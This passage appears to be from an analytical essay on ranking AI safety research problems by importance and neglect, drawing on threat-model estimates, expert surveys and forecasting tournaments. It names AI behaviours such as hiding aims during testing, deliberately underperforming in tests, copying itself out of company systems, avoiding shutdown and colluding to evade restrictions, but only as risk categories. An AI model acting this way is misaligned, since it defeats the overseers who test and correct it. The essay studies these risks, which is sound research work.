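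The chain does show which premises a piece of research would have to affect. Alignment research bears mainly on the third and fourth premises, and less on the first, that powerful systems become feasible. AI has advanced so quickly since 2021 that the probability of the first premise should now be much higher than 65%. Raising it to 95% increases the total from 5% to 7.5%, but the importance of every problem within this threat model rises in the same proportion, so their relative importance doesn't change.

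People who agree on the overall probability can still disagree about the individual premises. The philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous software engineer both arrived at 2%. Wallace doubts that the systems will be feasible by 2070 but considers serious damage almost certain if the first three premises hold. The engineer expects the systems and expects alignment to be hard, but gives only a 10% chance of trillion-dollar damage, because early warnings would let people correct the problem in time. If those corrections failed and that 10% rose to the original report's 65%, the total would go from about 2% to 15%. By the engineer's estimates, research that keeps those corrections working is therefore very important, even though the remaining risk looks small. Disease burden similarly understates the importance of illnesses that treatment is already controlling.

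The number of premises can also distort the total. Someone who hesitates to go above 90% on anything will cut their estimate by 10% for each near-certain premise, and six of these cut it almost in half. Carlsmith acknowledges this bias and tried a version with three premises, which also came to about 5%. He admits this is weak reassurance, because he was already used to thinking in terms of six premises and had tried to keep his numbers consistent.

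The other estimates give more reason for concern. Multiplying the superforecasters' medians gives 0.2%, a fifth of the 1% they stated directly, and multiplying the answers of the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo gives 44% instead of 65%. Part of these gaps may not come from bias, because the product of several medians need not equal the median of the products, and Kokotajlo may have counted catastrophes that don't require all six premises. The bias would cancel out of the importance shares if it affected every threat model equally. But if one threat model has six steps and another is a single direct guess, the first will look less important because its author wrote it out more carefully.

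### How the list of scenarios changes the shares

A coherent forecaster gives a scenario the same total probability whether a list shows it as one item or as three, but a group's answers may change with the list. Suppose that a group, on average, divides its probability equally among the options on whatever list it receives. On the list used by Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, misaligned systems take control in three of the six options, so this group would give takeover 50%. (The survey's median respondent did give those three scenarios 50% in total.) If the list merged the three into one, takeover would be one option in four and get 25%. If it kept them separate but split misuse into terrorism, dictatorship and oligarchy, takeover would be three options in eight and get 37.5%. Research on preventing takeover, with 40% of the attention, would then have a neglect ratio of 1.25, 0.63 or 0.94, depending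 only on which list the group received.

Every respondent saw the same list of scenarios, so the survey cannot show how much the list affected their answers. A future survey could easily measure this effect by giving half the respondents a list with some of the scenarios merged.

Merging scenarios also affects the fraction of risk that a problem is said to remove. In the opening example, problem Y removes half of the third risk, which has a probability of 0.2, so its importance is 0.10. If an analyst merges that scenario with the second, Y removes a fifth of a combined risk of 0.5, and its importance is still 0.10. But an expert who sees only the merged description may remember that Y would "halve the risk" and answer 0.5, which raises Y's estimated importance to 0.25. Broader scenarios make it easier to credit a favourite research problem with preventing the whole scenario.

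Real scenarios also overlap. Misaligned systems might come to power through a war brought on by AI, and an analyst who counts that outcome under both headings counts its loss twice. Other scenarios are missing altogether. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) found no objective criterion for when a set of scenarios is large enough. They suspect that many current methods give only a lower bound on total risk. These gaps affect judgments of neglect because research on a problem gets no credit for preventing a scenario that nobody listed. "Other" had the highest median in the 2020 survey, but most of the scenarios that respondents described under it had no public write-up, so an analyst could hardly estimate which research would prevent them.

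### Models with estimated steps

Since 2025 several groups have tried to replace single guesses with models whose steps they can estimate separately. The AI risk management organisation SaferAI has gone furthest with misuse. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply how often someone starts a harmful sequence of events, the probability that it runs to completion, and the resulting harm. They first estimate these quantities without AI. Experts then estimate how each would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve test problems up to a given difficulty, and a simulation combines their answers by drawing many random values from the ranges they gave.

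For example, suppose that 20 criminal groups each attempt five attacks a year, that 10% of attacks succeed, and that each success costs $2 million. Expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises attempts to eight per group and the success rate to 18%, expected damage becomes $57.6 million a year.

Unlike a single chain of premises, a model like this can include alternative routes to the same harm, which lets it rank interventions. If two independent routes into a network each work 40% of the time, an attacker who tries both gets in 64% of the time. Closing one route lowers that to 40%, which removes three-eighths of the risk, while closing a step that both routes need removes all of it. The importance formula requires fractions like these, which follow from the model's structure.

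Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine of these models. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied estimates for one model in two rounds, with a discussion in between, and language models simulating experts supplied estimates for all nine. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated damage. The human experts disagreed much more about numbers of attackers, numbers of attempts and size of damage than about probabilities, and the simulated experts predicted less total risk than the humans did. The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions.

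Jackson and colleagues point out that simulated experts introduce their own circularity, because the estimates come from the same kind of system whose risks are in question. It is also unclear whether smaller steps improve accuracy. They are easier to match to evidence, but Murray and colleagues concede that specifying paths will miss others that an expert might have considered in one overall judgment. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, a post about the project, suspects that asking cybersecurity experts directly about the outcome would work better.

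None of this is yet a usable model of misalignment. SaferAI intends its method to cover loss of control but has tested it extensively only on cyberattacks, where analysts have past incidents and a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. Jackson and colleagues know of no equivalent catalogue for loss of control, and a world without AI provides no baseline for it. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) adds that event trees, which trace the possible consequences of a triggering event, assume a clear trigger. If people hand over control gradually, there may not be one. As an alternative, the paper examines mapping who is supposed to control what and looking for ways that control could become unsafe. This may well find dangers that an event tree would miss, but it produces no probabilities for the formula.

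One preprint, posted in June 2026, estimates a 12.8% probability of losing control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval of only 11.3% to 14.4%. Its inputs are published opinions about six threats and the barriers against them. The interval is narrow partly because the simulation treats errors in these inputs as unrelated, so they tend to cancel out.

The preprint also tests how much the total changes when groups of barriers get stronger or weaker, which is close to ranking research areas. Alignment techniques have the largest effect, followed by international governance and shutdown mechanisms, with access controls last. But alignment techniques fill three places in the diagram, governance and shutdown mechanisms two each, and access controls one. The ranking therefore follows the number of places the modeller gave each group, and a different diagram could easily reverse it.

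Experiments may eventually supply better inputs. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) proposes a score for loss-of-control risk and tests it against failure rates in contained simulations, because nobody can safely observe real loss of control. The simulations cover AI systems that develop beyond authorized limits, undermine other agents, pursue hidden objectives, or work together to evade restrictions. A score that predicted these failures would be useful evidence about one step in a threat model, but it would not give the probability that such a failure causes serious harm in the world. The experiment also cannot show whether the list of familiar precursors to loss of control is the right one, because its designers drew the four categories from that list.

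For now, ranking problems by importance may be more realistic than estimating their exact shares. Jackson and colleagues observe that two models can produce very different estimates of annual damage but the same answer about which intervention is worth more. A ranking is sometimes enough to compare neglect. If problem B is at least as important as problem A and gets less attention, B has the higher neglect ratio.

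### Performance on the four tests

Threat-model estimates pass the first of the four tests in principle, because expected loss is a common unit. The losses in the 2020 survey were roughly comparable because every scenario was an existential catastrophe by definition. Comparing an existential catastrophe with lesser harms requires an exchange rate, just as combining death with illness requires disability weights. SaferAI measures economic damage in dollars, which is a poor measure of losing control of the future. People also disagree about which outcomes count as existential catastrophes. The superforecasters gave only a 40% chance that permanent disempowerment would be one, compared with 95% in the original report. Carlsmith regards this as largely an ethical question, which a forecasting record can't settle.

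Modellers can check a flood model against flood records, but they have almost no observed harm against which to check the estimates for misalignment. The catastrophes in these scenarios have not happened, and Jackson and colleagues note that near misses are poorly documented. Estimates for cyber misuse are somewhat easier to check because attacks are common, although reports of the damage vary widely between sources.

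The estimates are also only weakly independent of the field. The respondents to the 2020 survey all worked in AI safety or governance, and they gave slightly higher probabilities to the scenarios closest to their own work. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* puts the difference at roughly 15% against 10%, based on the survey's graphs, which is enough to raise a neglect ratio by half. Carlsmith also acknowledges that the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it. The superforecasters were further removed from the field. Compared with Carlsmith, they rated alignment as more likely to be hard but a resulting catastrophe as much less likely.

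An analyst can pass the last test by publishing the scenarios, probabilities and fractions before counting any papers. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett settled their list before anyone used it to judge neglect. But they deliberately asked about threat models and not about interventions, so their survey contains no fractions. A critic who builds an importance scale on it has to supply their own fractions, usually after deciding which problem the field has neglected.

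## Asking experts which problems matter most

An importance scale built on threat models requires someone to guess how much of each risk a piece of research would remove. A survey can avoid that step by asking experts directly how important each research problem is. Several groups have run such surveys or similar ones, and their results differ partly because they asked different people different questions.

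People who work on a problem know the most about it, but their careers depend partly on its importance. AI researchers in general have less at stake, but many have never thought about how a system might hide its aims during testing.

Survey designers also have to decide whether respondents will rate risks or research areas. Ratings of risks supply the probabilities and losses in the importance formula, but not the fraction of each risk that research would remove. Ratings of research areas supply the importance $w_i$ directly, but don't show the respondent's reasoning. Someone who gives interpretability the top rating may expect it to remove a little of every risk or nearly all of one, and readers can't check either estimate.

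The question "How important is this area?" can mean how much harm depends on it, how much progress the next grant would buy, or how badly the area needs more people. Only the amount of harm belongs in a neglect ratio. If respondents rate the need for more people instead, their ratings already include neglect, and dividing them by attention counts neglect twice.

### Ranking research areas

Experts agree much more easily on a list of priorities than on their order. The 2026 Singapore Consensus recommends dozens of research directions, from harder tests of AI's hacking skills to checks on AIs that supervise other AIs, but doesn't rank them. This is probably one reason more than 100 people could agree, since nobody had to concede that their own topic mattered less than someone else's. An unranked list can't show whether a priority with 2% of the field's papers deserves 3% or 30%.

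In *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues ranked research areas for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 experts rated areas from a list of 105, choosing the categories that matched their expertise.

Respondents rated an area's importance by how strongly they agreed, from 1 to 5, that resolving its core challenges and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. They rated tractability by how strongly they agreed that another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, with a maximum of 25. The importance question works well for judging neglect because it leaves out both tractability and the attention an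 area already gets.

The table shows the five areas with the highest promise scores and three others, with the number of raters in brackets. The ranks are out of 76 because 29 areas received too few ratings.

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Rank by importance | Rank by promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which capabilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 | 1= | 1 |
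| Tests of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 | 5= | 2 |
| Tests for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 | 3= | 3 |
| Oversight and monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 | 5= | 4 |
| Tests of hacking capabilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 | 11= | 5 |
| Debate | 4.10 (10) | 3.50 (10) | 14.35 | 27 | 32 |
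| Eliciting latent knowledge | 4.25 (8) | 3.25 (8) | 13.81 | 19= | 39 |
| Controlling access to model weights | 4.75 (4) | 2.75 (4) | 13.06 | 3= | 44 |

Four of the top five areas had only three or four importance ratings each, so one more rating could have changed the order. A fourth importance rating of 3 ("neutral") would have dropped the top area to joint fourth, and a rating of 1 would have dropped it to joint 14th. Of the 76 areas, 29 had only three or four importance ratings, and just 14 had ten or more.

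The best-supported result near the top is sixth place, for detecting hidden capabilities, including those of models that deliberately underperform in tests. Sixteen people rated its importance and mostly agreed, so the margin of error is about a third of a point. The margin depends as much on agreement as on the number of raters. Twelve people rated the importance of AI architectures whose safety can be verified, but they disagreed so widely that their average of 3.92 has a margin of error of about a full point. O'Brien and colleagues describe the results as only directional.

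In Wentworth's story, Alice gives up on eliciting latent knowledge while Bob gets steady results from debate. The survey's respondents rated eliciting latent knowledge slightly more important and debate slightly more tractable, and debate scored higher on promise. Wentworth could cite the importance scores and Kwa the promise scores, but with eight and ten raters, the differences are far too small to support either of them. A larger survey with the same two questions could test whether the field is choosing tractable problems over important ones.

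Eight areas averaged at least 4 for importance but scored a full point or more lower for tractability. Six of them are security engineering:

- controlling access to model weights
- securing the supply chain for hardware and software
- protecting stored weights and encryption keys
- confidential computing, which runs models inside protected hardware
- preventing models from copying themselves out of a company's systems
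- detecting tampered models or poisoned training data

The other two are eliciting latent knowledge and understanding the mechanisms by which language models reason. O'Brien and colleagues call the eight areas "not tractable" at $10 million over two years and expect them to need larger, multi-year programmes. This somewhat overstates the ratings, which range from 2.75 to 3.5 on a scale where 3 is neutral, so respondents were on average closer to undecided than pessimistic. Tractability ratings also go out of date quickly, because better AI tools change what $10 million of research can achieve.

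The 29 unranked areas include everything on fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, and tests of AI's ability to automate AI research. Their absence from the ranking is not evidence of how important they are. O'Brien and colleagues spread their 515 invitations fairly evenly across categories, but 84% of the respondents who gave their field worked in machine learning or computer science. If only specialists rate an area, one with few specialists will usually get few ratings. A survey like this therefore provides the least information about the areas most likely to be neglected, much as burden figures are least reliable for diseases that few doctors recognize.

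O'Brien and colleagues conclude that tests for dangerous capabilities are "still undercapitalized" relative to their importance, although they didn't measure how much money any area receives. Their evidence is that five of the 31 respondents who prioritized this work named a lack of funding for talented researchers as the main bottleneck.

### Scores that already include neglect

The tractability question was about an *additional* $10 million, whose effect depends on how much money an area already has. In an area with $10 million, it doubles the funding. In an area with $100 million, it adds a tenth, which under logarithmic returns produces about a seventh as much progress. Respondents who took this into account gave lower ratings to well-funded areas, so the promise score probably includes some neglect. That is useful to a funder choosing where to put the next grant, but someone calculating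 a neglect ratio should use the importance column.

A score labelled "importance" can partly reflect how much people have already done about a problem. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) draws on an expert workshop and interviews with more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society. It describes its ten most important areas as those where "investment and coordinated action could yield the most significant improvements". By that description, an area that is already well protected should score low, even if its protections prevent a lot of harm.

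Suppose two security problems would cause equal harm if nobody worked on them. One gets 80% of the effort, which has removed most of its risk, and the other gets 20%. Their neglect ratios are 0.63 and 2.5, so the second is four times as neglected. If experts instead score the remaining room for improvement, at 20 and 80, the ratios become 0.25 and 4, and the second appears sixteen times as neglected.

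Gekker and colleagues also rank areas by cost-effectiveness, with quite different results. A national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems ranks first for importance, while an online hub of security resources ranks first for cost-effectiveness but isn't among the ten most important areas. Sharing information about incidents ranks high on both lists, at second for importance and sixth for cost-effectiveness.

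A set of specifications for high-quality security red-teaming ranked second for cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells red-teaming to AI developers and could profit if people followed this recommendation. The experts supplied the rankings, but Irregular's researchers helped design the interviews and the workshop. The paper discloses all of this, and independent reviewers at RAND, the research institute where several other authors work, read the disclosure before judging the methods. These precautions make deliberate bias less likely, but we still don't know which areas a team without a commercial interest would have put to the experts.

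### Rating risks instead of research

A Delphi study asks experts for numerical judgments in several rounds and lets them revise their answers after seeing the group's. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used this method with 272 experts from 37 countries. They recruited through direct invitations, referrals by colleagues, professional networks and a public form on which people could nominate themselves. Participants needed two years of relevant experience or three substantial contributions to work on AI risk and governance. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed them all. Between rounds, participants also read anonymous comments explaining the group's answers.

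The experts judged 24 risks, but rated severity only for those they claimed expertise in. Each risk had between 34 and 163 raters, far more than most areas in the earlier survey. For each risk, raters divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). A catastrophic outcome could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy. They did this once for business as usual and once assuming that governments and organisations made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

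| Risk | Mean severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics (racing between developers or states) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | under 10% |
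| Misalignment (not in the top five) | – | about 17% | 9% |

The five most severe risks are within 0.05 points of each other, so their order means little. Misalignment falls outside the top five, although raters gave it a higher chance of catastrophe than false information. Mean severity treats the five levels as evenly spaced, but the financial thresholds rise by a factor of 100 or 1,000 at each step. A risk certain to cause "substantial" harm and a risk with equal chances of negligible and catastrophic harm both have a mean of 3. Even at the lowest loss for each level, the expected cost is $1 million for the first and $50 billion for the second. The chance of catastrophe is therefore a better measure than the mean for anyone who cares mainly about preventing catastrophes.

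Neither column can rank problems within alignment. The misalignment category includes reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the measure a system is trained on), goal misgeneralization (learning an aim that fits the training data but leads to unwanted behaviour elsewhere), deception and power-seeking. A researcher choosing among these problems gets the same figure, 17%, for all of them. The category also overlaps with dangerous capabilities, which include deception and mass harm by misaligned systems, so an analyst can't simply add the figures for the two categories.

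The fall from 17% to 9% suggests that raters considered about half of the catastrophic risk from misalignment avoidable, but doesn't show which research would avoid it. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of the mitigations brief and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies.

They acknowledge other weaknesses too. Their panel consisted of specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasting, and such specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. People who nominate themselves for a study of AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and rating only their own specialities may push their estimates up further. About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. The severity scale has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, and it puts permanent authoritarian rule on the same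 level as a million deaths, although many people would consider such rule much worse.

Saeri and colleagues also didn't ask which mitigations work or how tractable each risk is, which they list as a limitation. The omission makes their results less useful for setting a budget but more useful as a measure of importance.

Participants disagreed most about catastrophic outcomes, especially for risks such as misalignment that have no historical record to base an estimate on. Some thought misalignment was unlikely but would be rapidly catastrophic if it occurred, while others thought it implausible with current AI architectures. As in the 2020 survey of scenarios, few participants may hold a view close to the average.

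MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's summary for general readers, highlights the finding that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. In the paper, Saeri and colleagues explain that 10% is only a convenient reference level, and that small changes to the severity scale could move individual risks across it. They also warn against combining the 18 figures to estimate the chance of at least one catastrophe, because the risks are probably correlated.

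### How the question changes the ranking

All 272 experts also chose the three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 27%, followed by power centralization at 24%. Overreliance on AI ranked 8th for concern but 20th for severity. Competitive dynamics and false information were in the top five for severity but not for concern.

The question was different, and so was the group answering it, because experts could now choose risks outside their own speciality. Saeri and colleagues suggest that such risks may have been more salient to the experts, or that the severity scale missed something they cared about. The study can't distinguish these explanations, so people who disagree about whether overreliance is neglected can each cite a ranking that supports them, 8th place for those who think it is and 20th for those who don't.

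The contrast is even larger among AI researchers in general. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 researchers for University College London in June and July 2024 (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026). They asked an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and sorted the answers into categories. Existential risk accounted for 3.4% of answers, and alignment and control for 4.0%. Malicious use was the most common worry, at 10.6%, followed by misuse and misinformation.

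AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The group asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 5% for most wordings of the question and 10% for one.

The two results are compatible, because a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening. The 3.4% also doesn't measure extinction's share of importance. If every researcher attributed 40% of AI's expected harm to misinformation and 30% to extinction, none of them would name extinction as their main worry.

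The open question didn't prompt people with a list, but the categories used to group their answers still affected the ranking. If O'Donovan and colleagues had combined existential risk with alignment and control, the new category would have had up to 7.4% of answers and could have ranked fourth, ahead of job losses. The mix of respondents also affected the results. Among researchers who consider artificial general intelligence inevitable, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who don't.

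O'Donovan and colleagues object that the 2023 survey treated researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and excluded other ways of thinking about risk. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports similar complaints. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part because many were written from an "AI-doomer" perspective. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part but regretted it, partly because the questions didn't specify how extinction would happen. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at Hugging Face, pointed out that the sample excluded the main conferences on AI ethics. Other critics noted that AI Impacts had received money from funders concerned about existential risk.

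AI Impacts replies that its invitation didn't mention risk, and that about 95% of people who answered any question finished the survey. It also asked half of the respondents about everyday harms before mentioning extinction. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median answer of 5%, so an excess of worried researchers among the respondents can't explain the result.

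AI Impacts adds that 15% of the people it contacted responded, compared with 4% for the University College London survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6%, but that figure counts everyone who started their survey. They analysed 4,260 responses, from about 4% of the people they invited.

These replies deal well with the suspicion that the survey mostly attracted people who were already worried, but they are less convincing about framing. People who have barely thought about extinction are probably the most likely to be influenced by how the question is framed, and some may write 5% just to mean "small". AI Impacts considers this unlikely, because someone who believed the chance was one in a million would be more likely to write 0% or 1%. But it also cites an experiment in which respondents first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and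 then answered in the form "1 in X". Their probabilities of extinction were nearly a million times lower. AI Impacts regards this as a single surprising result that may not replicate, and advises treating its own respondents' forecasts as rough estimates.

This dispute matters a great deal for the claim that alignment as a whole is neglected compared with work on misinformation or bias. It matters less for comparing problems within alignment, because the overall level of risk cancels out of the neglect ratios.

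### How the surveys do on the four tests

None of these surveys measures the importance of research problems in a common unit. In O'Brien and colleagues' results, 40 of the 76 ranked areas averaged at least 4 for importance, and the lowest average was 2. Used as weights, these ratings would make the most important area count only 2.5 times as much as the least important. Among the diseases in the NIH comparison, depression causes more than a hundred times the burden of peptic ulcer disease. Differences between research problems could be just as large, but a scale of agreement can't show them, because a problem whose solution might prevent a few hundred deaths and one whose solution might prevent extinction can both score 5.

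The Delphi study comes closer, because an analyst could turn its probabilities into expected losses by choosing a figure for each level of harm. The result would depend heavily on the figure for catastrophe, which has no upper limit. A future survey could avoid both problems by asking each respondent to divide 100 points among research problems in proportion to the harm that depends on them. The answers would be shares of importance, although respondents would still need to know enough about every problem to compare them.

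Most of the ratings also can't be checked against observed harm. Records of past cybercrime can partly inform an estimate of its importance, but there is no comparable record to help settle a disagreement about the importance of eliciting latent knowledge. Surveying more experts would make the average more precise, but it wouldn't correct an error that most of them share.

The experts who were asked the most useful questions are the least independent. O'Brien and colleagues mainly invited people who had written papers exemplifying the areas on their list, then asked them to rate areas they knew. Because the answers were anonymous, the team couldn't check whether respondents favoured their own work. The researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues are mostly further from alignment research, but they were asked about their worries, and their answers provide little evidence about the importance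 of particular research problems.

The surveys are better at fixing the measure in advance, since each team settled its questions before collecting answers, and O'Brien and colleagues publish the averages for all 76 ranked areas. But a critic can still choose among the published results afterwards. Access control tied for third on importance but came 44th on promise, so a critic can quote the first rank to call it neglected or the second to dispute that.

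## Forecasting future failures and scoring the forecasters

A forecast with a deadline and a clearly stated outcome can be tested against events, whereas nobody can show that a rating of 4.25 for eliciting latent knowledge is wrong. A forecaster who makes many such forecasts builds up a record that readers can trust whether or not the forecaster belongs to the field.

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better. If an event occurs, a forecaster who gave it 80% scores 0.04, and one who gave it 30% scores 0.49. Exaggerating makes a forecaster's expected score worse. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance can expect a score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by saying 60%. Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*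 that honesty is the best strategy under such a rule, whatever other forecasters say.

Prizes can't reward forecasters for correctly predicting extinction, because nobody would be left to collect them. Lehmann compares this to asking employees whether their firm will go bankrupt when they get paid only if it survives. They do best by answering that the risk is zero. Forecasters of AI catastrophe therefore have to earn trust on short-run questions, and anyone using their long-run estimates has to assume that skill at short-run forecasting carries over to long-run forecasting.

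### A record that favours neither side

The largest test of that assumption is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had 169 superforecasters and domain experts predict risks from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, and try to persuade each other. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger 2023) reports that the participants disagreed widely and that their views converged very little.

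By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Four of these questions concerned AI's performance on tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

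| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more than the experts. But across all 38 questions the two were almost equally accurate, with only 0.18 standard deviations between the best and worst groups of participants. The experts had also expected more progress in climate technology than the superforecasters had, and were less accurate there. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram, while the superforecasters' was $4.50 and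 the actual cost was $7.50.

Both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public. Individually, though, they did not beat either an algorithm that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the trend line.

Short-run accuracy in the tournament had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-run risk, so analysts can't use it to choose between importance estimates. If the most accurate participants had mostly been worried about AI, or mostly unworried, their view would deserve extra weight. But an analyst who kept only the most accurate quarter would still have the original disagreement, and one who gave that quarter more weight would get about the same average as before.

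Despite this result, forecasting skill could still be useful for long-run questions. Many participants who disagreed strongly about extinction had given similar answers to the short-run questions, so no outcome could have favoured one side. The four AI questions also all depended on how fast AI improved, and someone could have answered them all well without any opinion about whether AI systems would hide their aims. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists (superforecasters gave this 1%, experts 9%). The answers will provide more evidence about the speed of AI progress, but hardly any about alignment.

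Even a strong correlation would have helped less than it seems, because it would show which overall level of AI risk to believe, and that level cancels out of a neglect ratio. To judge neglect, we need forecasters' views on how the risk divides among problems.

### What forecasters expect to go wrong

A newer project comes closer to this. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month. In its ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panellists estimated the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for a sample of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that such an event,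 if it happens, will happen by 2035. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a one-in-three chance by 2035, so the panel may start to build a record on this question fairly soon.

Panellists most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and from cyberattacks. Autonomous or AI-assisted weapons came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

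We can't use these causes to rank alignment problems, because they describe where the harm would occur, not why the system failed. An AI system running a power grid might black out a city because it exploited a flaw in its performance target, learned a subtly wrong goal in training, was hiding an aim, or had an ordinary bug. All four would count as infrastructure errors. At best, the list separates accidents from misuse, and even that is difficult for cyberattacks, which an AI agent could carry out without instructions. The Delphi study described by MIT also puts all alignment problems in a single category.

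Every event that meets the threshold counts equally, whether it kills 50 people or millions, so the most common cause may not be the most important. Suppose infrastructure errors cause 90% of qualifying events and kill 100 people each time, while AI systems escaping control cause 1% and kill a million each time. Averaged over all qualifying events, infrastructure errors then cause 90 deaths per event and escapes cause 10,000.

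The panel's experts also estimated the probability of a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. They considered two scenarios, one in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030 and another in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

| Median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
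|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the rapid scenario, the median expert attributed about two thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with about 30% in the slow scenario. Forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and prompt governments to act.

The panel's record is a reason to give the rapid column more weight than its members might. In April and May 2026, they forecast the length of the longest software task that an AI model would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that a model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes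 before the survey closed. If progress is rapid, threat models that require very capable systems should get a larger share of importance, though the panel didn't estimate how much larger.

### Eight weeks of argument

Forecasters might agree about AI risk if they argued for long enough. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 22 people for what it called an adversarial collaboration. Eleven were domain experts worried about AI, and eleven were skeptics, nine of them superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading, debating and holding video calls. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

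The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants who changed their estimates didn't attribute the change to the project's arguments. Of the six worried participants who lowered theirs, three cited the attention policymakers and the public had given AI risk since GPT-4's release. Each group could summarize the other's case well, so they hadn't misunderstood each other.

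Participants also looked for cruxes, short-term questions whose answers would change their long-term estimates. A worried participant might start with a 25% estimate that the catastrophe will happen and find a question with a 20% chance of a reassuring answer. That answer would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and the other answer would raise it to 29.7%. The institute calculates that such a question is 5% to 10% as informative as learning for certain whether the catastrophe happens.

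One of the best cruxes was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself autonomously and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities were weaker cruxes, although people often argue about them.

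Much of the disagreement was about timing. The worried group put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 40%, and the skeptics put it at 30%. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. The skeptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the many species that died out after humans arrived.

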